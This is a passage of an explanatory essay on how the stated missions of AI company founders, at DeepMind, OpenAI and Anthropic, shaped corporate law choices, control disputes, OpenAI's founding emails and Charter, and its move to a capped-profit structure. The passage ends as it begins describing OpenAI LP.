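# How founders' stated long-term missions shape the governance and commercial choices of AI companies

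## Missions, company law and how to tell whether a mission matters

When they started, the founders of several companies that now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems said publicly that AI could end or transform civilisation, and that their company existed to make its development go well. A company's mission here means the long-term purpose that it or its founders state publicly, such as ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. These companies have since raised very large sums from investors, taken on customers, and gone to court over who controls them. People, including the founders themselves, disagree about how far the missions shaped those choices.

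Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg and Liang Wenfeng are useful comparisons because neither built his company on a warning about AI. Zuckerberg's social media company, Meta, pays for its AI work with advertising revenue, and Liang's hedge fund paid for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

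Many of these people believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may come soon, and that it could be catastrophic or hugely beneficial. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The risk of the worst outcomes, human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is called existential risk. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Dario Amodei spoke of "a gigantic difference" between how AI will go if people pay little attention to safety and how it will go if they are obsessed with it.

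People who hold this belief can conclude that nobody should build AGI yet, or that careful people should build it before careless ones do. Building it first takes money, chips and customers, so a sincere founder can still run a company that looks, from outside, much like any other fast-growing technology firm.

### Who controls a company

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so most of the relevant law is Delaware's. A board of directors manages the company or oversees the managers who do. Shareholders elect the directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions such as mergers, but they do not run the business.

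A founder whose shares carry extra votes can keep control of a company while owning little of it. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) noted that Zuckerberg's 13.6 per cent of Meta's equity gave him a firm majority of the votes. Insiders' shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for the public's.

Some founders have instead given power over the board to people whom investors did not choose. A nonprofit parent controls the company that runs OpenAI's business, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects part of Anthropic's board. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians", agents who answer only to themselves. The usual worry is that guardians will do too little to stop the company from sliding towards profit, since it needs investors'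 money and its staff hold shares. The *Harvard Law Review*'s survey *Artificial Intelligence* calls this "amoral drift".

Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee, and boycotts and lawsuits followed. A year later Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted. The sample is tiny, since Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in an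 arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the case shows that guardians can have power over a company without achieving its mission.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may pursue a mission only if it eventually leads to value for shareholders. The best-known ruling is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware case about the classified advertising site craigslist. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned most of the shares, ran the site as a public service and charged for very little. eBay owned a minority stake. Newmark and Buckmaster feared that eBay would gain control by buying shares from their heirs, so they adopted a "poison pill", a plan that dilutes any buyer whose holding passes a set level. The judge refused to uphold it. He wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities, but that by choosing a for-profit form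 and accepting millions of dollars from eBay, they had taken on a duty to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

The duty to maximise shareholders' wealth is looser in practice than it sounds. Under the business judgment rule, courts reviewing everyday decisions do not second-guess a rational view that a charitable gift, better pay or a particular company culture will eventually benefit shareholders. But Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to show that their policy benefited shareholders, and courts look harder at defences against a takeover. Commentators still disagree about the duty itself. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) reports that some regard it as a default that a company's founders can adjust, while others read the craigslist case as making it mandatory.

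Only shareholders can sue over a breach, and only in their capacity as shareholders. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most investors own shares across the whole economy, so Meta's directors should avoid profits that damage the economy. Laster dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to the shareholders of their own company, as holders of its stock, although a company can write a different duty into its charter. This is a serious gap for AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would own no shares in the company that caused it.

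A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance three things, without assigning them weights: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Directors owe no duty to the people the company exists to benefit, who for a company with Anthropic's mission are nearly everyone alive, so those people cannot sue over the balance.

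Only a small group of shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They must own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private PBC worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion, but it falls to $2 million once the company lists. Listing therefore allows many more shareholders to sue, though most of them will have bought the stock to make money. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit. The board chooses the standards for the report, and the Code does not require the company to publish it, though the company's charter or bylaws may.

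No Delaware court had ruled on these duties until July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to students. When it ran short of cash, its board accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, saying that the directors should have searched harder for a better deal. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict their duty to balance. He dismissed the suit because the shareholders had complained about price and had not adequately addressed the other two interests that directors must balance. Sidley's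 *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reports that he read the "sound judgment" test as a test for waste, which a plaintiff can meet only by showing that the company got essentially nothing in exchange.

This gives a mission-minded board real discretion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on the sale of Twitter to Musk in 2022. Gadinis says that directors who distrusted Musk as an owner would still have breached their duties by refusing such a high offer, and that the PBC form exists to avoid that situation.

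But a board that may turn down money for the sake of the mission may also take it after an informed discussion. *A Strong First Step* (2025) points out that courts defer to the board either way, so a suit over too much attention to profit meets the same obstacle as a suit over too little. The form's designers wanted to protect directors of a business who put other aims ahead of profit. Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that when an organisation that began with a mission adopts the form, the same protection covers directors who depart from the mission. The MPower case does not test that argument, because the plaintiffs complained about price and not about the company's neglect of students. There is little other experience to go on, since the listed PBCs before Anthropic, which included the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were few and far smaller.

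A charity has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its purpose, and its assets are permanently committed to that purpose. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes OpenAI's founding charter, under which the organisation's property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose and no private person could benefit from its income or assets. Because a charity has no owner to object when directors stray, the state's attorney general does so instead. This role comes from English law, where the Crown's lawyers defended subjects who could not defend themselves, including charities, as The ALI Adviser explains. According to NAAG, the national association of attorneys general, these officials oversee the use of charitable funds, see that nonprofit directors fulfil their duties, and often review plans to move a charity's assets into a for-profit company. The California attorney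 general's office began questioning OpenAI about such a plan in December 2024, The Markup (2025) reported.

An attorney general has less power over a business that a charity controls than over the charity itself. Page Hedley, Tyler Whitmer and three others, writing as Not For Private Gain (2025), warned the attorneys general of California and Delaware about this when OpenAI proposed to put a public benefit corporation (PBC) under its nonprofit. The attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's directors to the mission. But the PBC's directors, including any the nonprofit elected, would by default only have to balance the mission against profit, and only shareholders could sue them for failing to do so. The five added that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit, though the Delaware statute had existed for more than a decade.

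### Three relations and five questions

Under all of these legal forms, most decisions never reach a court, so a company's form alone cannot show whether its mission mattered. A mission can relate to a choice in three ways. It *explains* the choice if it caused it. It *legitimates* the choice if the company acted for other reasons and used the mission as a justification. It *constrains* the company if it rules out something profitable that the company would otherwise have done. A mission can explain many choices without constraining the company. For example, founders who think that safety depends on their reaching AGI first have a mission-based reason to raise as much money as they can.

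Five questions help to tell the relations apart.

1. Did the statement come before the choice?
2. Did the choice cost revenue, control or speed?
3. Would a company without the mission have done the same?
4. Could anyone enforce the statement?
5. Did the company change the wording once it began to bind?

A mission statement that predates a decision shows that the company didn't invent the reason to justify it. The statement counts for more if it was specific, since "benefit humanity" fits almost any decision. Evidence that the company lost money by following its mission is better. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The cost has to be net, though, because a company that turns away one customer may win three others who like its principles. A company's legal form can also be costly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to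 watch* suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares lower because it is a PBC.

The comparison with a company that lacks the mission is the hardest to make, because nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without it. The judge in the craigslist case attempted this comparison. Free listings drew a huge audience that brokers and employers then paid to reach, so he concluded that giving the service away was a sales tactic any business might use.

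Some of a company's promises are enforceable, while it keeps others only because its leaders want to, or because staff and customers would notice if it didn't. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto wasn't binding. When a company rewords its mission, the timing matters more than the edit. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's incorporation documents and found that the company promised AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 and "for the long term benefit of humanity" in later versions. Nothing suggests that the old wording had stopped anyone from doing what they wanted, so the change is not strong evidence of anything.

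Larkfield is an invented company, a private public benefit corporation (PBC). The day it was founded, its founders promised on its website not to release any model that might help someone make a biological weapon until outside testers had cleared it. Three years later, Larkfield finishes a new model and holds it back for four months of outside tests. In the fourth month, a hospital chain gives up waiting and signs a $200 million contract with a rival. Larkfield's chief executive tells reporters that the whole delay was a sacrifice for humanity. Six months later, with another model nearly ready, the company changes "outside testers" in the promise to "qualified testers", which lets its own staff do the testing.

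Larkfield made a specific promise three years before the delay, so it did not invent the promise to excuse a late product. The delay lost the company a large contract. Suppose, though, that its data centre opened only at the end of the third month, and that it could not have served the model to anyone before then. The tests would then have held up the release by only one month. Suppose also that a competitor with no mission held back a similar model for six weeks because its insurers insisted. Without its mission, Larkfield would then still have tested the model, but less, and released it at the end of month three. Nobody could have forced it to wait longer, because the promise was on a website and not in the charter, and a board that had discussed the matter properly would have been safe from its shareholders anyway. The company later loosened the wording of the promise when keeping it threatened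 to delay a second release.

The mission explains why Larkfield used outsiders and tested for longer than its competitor. It constrained the company for about a month, causing it to lose a contract, but constrained it far less after the rewording. It also served to justify a three-month wait for a building.

One act can fit several relations because it involves several decisions, such as whether to delay, for how long, and what to tell reporters. Different people also make those decisions for different reasons, and one person can have mixed motives. The judge in the craigslist case accepted that Newmark and Buckmaster sincerely believed the site should not maximise shareholders' wealth. He also found that they had adopted the poison pill to punish eBay for competing with them, and had then described it as a defence of craigslist's culture.

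## Founding AI labs on a warning about AI, 2010 to 2018

### DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, talked about AGI and its risks when a lot of people found the subject "completely bonkers", as he later told TIME. In 2011 he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He guessed that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He put the chance that it would wipe people out soon afterwards at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. But he thought researchers would need some concrete understanding of how AGI would work before they could figure out how to make it safe, and that belief is a reason to build AGI even while fearing it.

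Demis Hassabis talked more about AI's benefits. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 magazine profile based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, gives the company's mission as to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis did not need to sell DeepMind, because it had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and it bought the company for about $600 million in January 2014.

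As part of its deal to buy DeepMind, Google agreed to set up a safety and ethics board. Citing one person familiar with the deal, Hodson reports that the two companies had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any AGI that DeepMind created under the board's control. Google would own DeepMind without controlling its most valuable product. Another source said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions.

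If that account is right, the founders won a large concession, but it applied only to a technology nobody had built. In 2016 Hassabis told *MIT Technology Review* that DeepMind was "nowhere near anything we would be worried about" and that the board was mostly getting its members up to speed (reproduced in pbokelly, 2016, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*). He expected to disclose the members' names shortly. Three years later DeepMind still hadn't, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the members were independent or what they did.

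In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, whose work was far from AGI. The division handled British patients' records, and Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, who ran it, had written in 2016 that "at no stage" would anyone link that data to Google accounts, products or services. Hodson found that the partner hospitals got three days' notice of the change. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospitals' consent. Suleyman had set up an independent panel to review the division's work, but it had no power to stop the transfer. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned, reportedly because he thought the panel was window-dressing. Its chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed, and argued that members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

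DeepMind's leaders also spent years asking for legal independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks the month before. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) includes among the options a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind more separate from Google, and a nonprofit-style legal structure. According to The Verge Today, the founders argued for the nonprofit-style structure because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Such a structure could have covered everything DeepMind did, whereas the Ethics Board's power depended on the arrival of AGI.

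Google had little reason to agree. It was DeepMind's only shareholder, covered its losses (£282 million in 2017), and wanted to make money from the research. The founders could have refused to sell in 2013, but by 2021 their strongest remaining threat was to resign and take loyal researchers with them. Singh writes that when the talks ended, DeepMind's work was to go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

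DeepMind kept a good deal of day-to-day freedom, which its staff still cared about years later. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared losing Hassabis in a reshuffle meant the end of the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. The mission explains why the founders asked for the Ethics Board and the new legal structure, but there is no public evidence that either request ever stopped Google from doing something it wanted.

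### OpenAI's founding promises

The review agreement was secret until 2019, so in 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman saw Google simply as the owner of the leading AGI laboratory. Musk had already told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as quoted in the software firm Spiria's essay *Artificial Intelligence*. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

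That email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to it. Two hostile parties chose much of what became public, some passages are redacted, and much of the bargaining happened by phone. Still, the founders wrote these messages years before they were arguing a court case, so the messages are better evidence of motive than anything either side has said since.

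Altman first planned for a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. By November he was proposing a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

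The founders filed the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015, according to registration papers from OpenAI (2017). That same day, Musk and Altman were trading drafts of the opening of the public announcement. In his version, Musk described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". In its filings for 2016 and 2017, as quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it would advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

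The announcement's promise about motive was not binding, but the certificate of incorporation was, because an attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose. By 2025 its purpose clause read "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and it barred "the private gain of any person", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

In 2016 OpenAI also told the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, that sharing research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release software under open-source licences, according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It said it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. The Himalayan Times also quotes OpenAI as saying that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products". These were statements of plans and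 intentions, which leave more room to change course than commitments would.

The mission also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and both drafts included a warning that the pay would be low. When Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding team ended up on $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator's start-ups, which was low only by the standards of the field. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Giving up profit cost OpenAI no money at this stage because it had no product to sell, and it helped recruit researchers who could have earned much more elsewhere.

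Musk thought that $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told the other founders to announce a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI later put Musk's donations to the nonprofit at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026) puts Musk's donations at $38 million. With either figure, the nonprofit received roughly an eighth of the $1 billion Musk wanted to announce.

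### Openness, Google and the cost of computing

Within a month of OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, partly agreed. On 2 January 2016 he wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, openness would help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

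OpenAI disclosed some of this. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI also said on an early mission page that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. It did not tell the public that recruitment was part of the reason for openness. In the terms of the previous section, the mission partly explains the policy and partly served to justify it. Musk's lawyers later complained that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open source. The emails weaken that complaint, because Musk had agreed at the outset that openness would be temporary.

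In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Brockman to pay whatever it took to get the best people. Judging from his private messages, the fear seems to have been sincere, and it pushed OpenAI to spend more and move faster.

His wish for independence from big companies cost OpenAI little money. That September, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if it would evaluate and promote Microsoft's products. Musk said the offer made him nauseous. Within days, Microsoft had dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave at any time, while leaving the $50 million discount unchanged.

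Computing power soon became a much bigger problem. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that a laboratory now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive, because researchers had learned to run single experiments across hundreds of chips. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost about $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Donors could cover that, but he expected the bill to grow exponentially and thought AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware.

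### The fight over control, 2017 to 2018

Brockman met Musk on 13 July 2017 and reported afterwards that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's plans for AI as "another reason to change course", and Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018 and later a government project. *Not For Private Gain* quotes Altman as saying, also in 2017, that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

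The talks turned to who would run the new company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote up Brockman and Sutskever's position on 28 August. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They would accept near-full control by Musk for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. They also wanted larger stakes for themselves, and Brockman still leaned towards an equal split. Musk called this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start a company.

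Musk wanted most of the equity. In messages between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September, one of them describes him as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50 to 60 per cent. OpenAI (2024) attributes the line to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI says Musk also insisted on being chief executive.

OpenAI's summary is less than fair to Musk about control of the board. It quotes his email of 13 September as saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but leaves out the words that follow, "but this will change quickly". Musk proposed to appoint four directors, with three seats for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. The board would grow to twelve or sixteen as investors and independents joined, and at sixteen his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

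But under the rules, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four of the seven directors, Musk's side could have blocked every newcomer and kept its majority indefinitely. Two days later, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as the proposed new company.

The evidence for the claim about Mars is much weaker. OpenAI says that on one call Musk told the others he did not care about equity for himself and just needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI published this while fighting his lawsuit and provided no message from 2017 to support it, and none of the released emails mentions Mars. The claim is plausible, given how often Musk has talked about settling Mars, but it is one side's recollection of a phone call. If it is accurate, Musk wanted OpenAI to fund his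 separate mission of settling Mars.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman backed out. In an email headed "Honest Thoughts" they told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever his current intentions. They wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. (Hassabis had by then signed an agreement meant to prevent Google, but not Hassabis himself, from having sole control of AGI.) They offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep Musk involved.

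They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had avoided the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough. They questioned the motives of Altman, who had resisted Musk's terms more firmly than they had. They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

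Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Of all the choices OpenAI's founders made before 2018, this refusal is the one their mission is most likely to have constrained. The principle that no one person should control AGI was specific, Brockman and Sutskever had stated it to Zilis three weeks earlier, and acting on it put their main donor's money at risk. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Altman gave the same reason in court that year, testifying that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". But plenty of founders with no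 mission would also turn down an investor who wanted most of the shares and the top job, and Altman wanted that job too. Sutskever and Brockman had also come within a day of accepting. Self-interest had already made the decision close, and the mission probably tipped it.

By July 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had all accepted that OpenAI might have to stop being a nonprofit. It remained one through the autumn because they could not agree on who would control the for-profit that replaced it, not because of its mission. Staying a nonprofit may also have helped OpenAI raise money, since Altman told Zilis that one potential donor disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI dropped it.

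The founders then considered an initial coin offering, which would have raised money by selling digital tokens. Altman warned Musk on 21 January 2018 that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns". Ten days later Musk rejected the idea because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility, and said that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that their "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. In the same email he reported an "appetite" for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it.

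Musk preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. He forwarded an argument for doing so from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete with Google, and that by publishing its work it might be helping Google for free. He argued that becoming a for-profit would distract OpenAI with product work and expose it to pressure from investors. Tesla could instead serve as its "cash cow" by selling self-driving cars and spending the revenue on AI. Musk called this the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought it was unlikely to work.

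According to OpenAI, the offer came with an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would rise exponentially, and the team turned it down because they did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had raised a more principled objection the previous September, when they thought Musk might buy a chip company through Tesla. They wrote that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". The same objection applied with more force to putting all of OpenAI inside Tesla. Like DeepMind, OpenAI would have had a parent that was free to overrule it, but it would have had no Ethics Board.

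Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he told staff at a farewell meeting that they should pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and that he would do his own AI research at Tesla. Michigan Public says more simply that he wanted control and the others disagreed. The emails are consistent with both accounts. Musk had lost the argument over control the previous September, and in January he wrote that, unless things changed, his involvement would "drop to near zero", because he did not want people to think he had more influence than he did. He later started a rival company and sued, and the two sides fought over these messages in court.

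### The Charter

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied, "Sounds fine". OpenAI published the charter that month.

In its Charter, OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI "for the benefit of all", and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The last phrase seems to reflect a lesson from the argument with Musk seven months earlier. It is weaker than the guarantee Sutskever and Brockman had demanded, that no one person would control AGI, because it leaves OpenAI to decide how much concentration is undue.

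The Charter then says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interests, and normally that person can sue if you breach it, but humanity can't. OpenAI's directors did have an enforceable duty in 2018, but they owed it to the charity and its purpose, and would have owed it without the Charter. In the next sentence, OpenAI anticipates "needing to marshal substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, but not to rule them out. Eight days before Altman sent Musk the draft, Zilis had reported that Altman was already working on a way for large companies to invest in OpenAI with their returns capped at 50 times their money.

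In the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists this promise among the Charter's commitments, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

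Taken literally, this clause in OpenAI's Charter would require the company to give up what could be the most valuable product in history to a competitor. It is much more specific than a promise to benefit humanity, and unlike most of the Charter, it sets a condition that outsiders could argue about. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were value-aligned, and the likeliest candidate was Google's DeepMind. Sutskever and Brockman had said the previous September that DeepMind's chief could create an AGI dictatorship, so they seem unlikely to have helped Google under this clause, however close it came to AGI.

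None of these clauses had legal force of its own in 2018. The Charter was a statement on a website, and no rival or member of the public could have sued to enforce it. An attorney general might have cited it as evidence of how OpenAI understood its charitable purpose, but would have had to base a case on the certificate and charity law. The Charter gained some contractual force a year later, when OpenAI wrote it into the agreements that investors and staff signed with its new capped-profit company. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, they leave out the promise to step aside for a rival.

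## Raising capital for a stated mission, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's founders had accepted since 2017 that they might need investors. On 11 March 2019, a year after Musk left the board, they announced a new company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to grow "much faster than we'd planned", and that this would require billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff.

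### Why the mission was said to need investors

The founders argued that OpenAI's mission required it to build AGI, that building AGI required vast computing power, and that donations could not pay for it.

The first step, from OpenAI's mission to building AGI, is the weakest. The mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. When OpenAI announced an investment from Microsoft in July 2019, Brockman wrote that the mission covered AGI "whether built by us or not" (OpenAI, 2019). Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that OpenAI was trying to build AGI but that building it was not the mission. A charity with the same purpose could have researched safety, advised governments or scrutinised Google, and would have needed millions of dollars, not billions. Building AGI follows from the mission only if you also believe that somebody will build it soon anyway, and that a leading laboratory can influence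 the outcome far more than an outsider can. Altman believed something like this in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it to justify taking investors' money, though it is also a convenient belief for people who would like to build AGI.

The claim about computing power has held up much better. In 2017 OpenAI's software beat a top player of the video game Dota 2, and the founders began to discuss a for-profit company soon afterwards. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (AM 870 The Answer, 2026) reports that Sutskever told the jury at the 2026 trial that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims at the time. But GPT-3, the language model OpenAI finished in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in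 training) as GPT-2, from a year earlier, and was far more capable. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped discover the "scaling laws", which Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* summarises as the finding that more data and computing power improve performance without new algorithms.

In October 2019 Altman said that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Donations in the billions are possible, since United Way, a very large American charity, raises $4.6 billion a year (Vanian, 2019). But OpenAI had received less than $150 million, and its research might have come to nothing. It also had to pay market rates for server time, while many of its corporate rivals belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses (Fortune, 2019). Even Musk agreed about the scale, writing in 2018, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." At the trial his own lawyer,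 Steven Molo, said it had become clear by 2017 that OpenAI would need more money (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 300 times the $38 million that Musk had donated, based on figures in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money. That is probably right if OpenAI had to compete with Google, but besides paying for computers, OpenAI wanted to offer staff "startup-like equity", which a charity cannot do. In 2017 Brockman had asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time Musk's lawyers showed that line to the jury, Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization,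 OpenAI president says in trial*. The diary line makes it hard to believe that he had only the mission in mind, though it does not prove that he wanted the new company in order to get rich.

### The capped-profit company

To raise capital, OpenAI had to decide how much investors could earn and who would be in charge. It created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which limited investors' returns. In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the returns. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and staff were limited partners.

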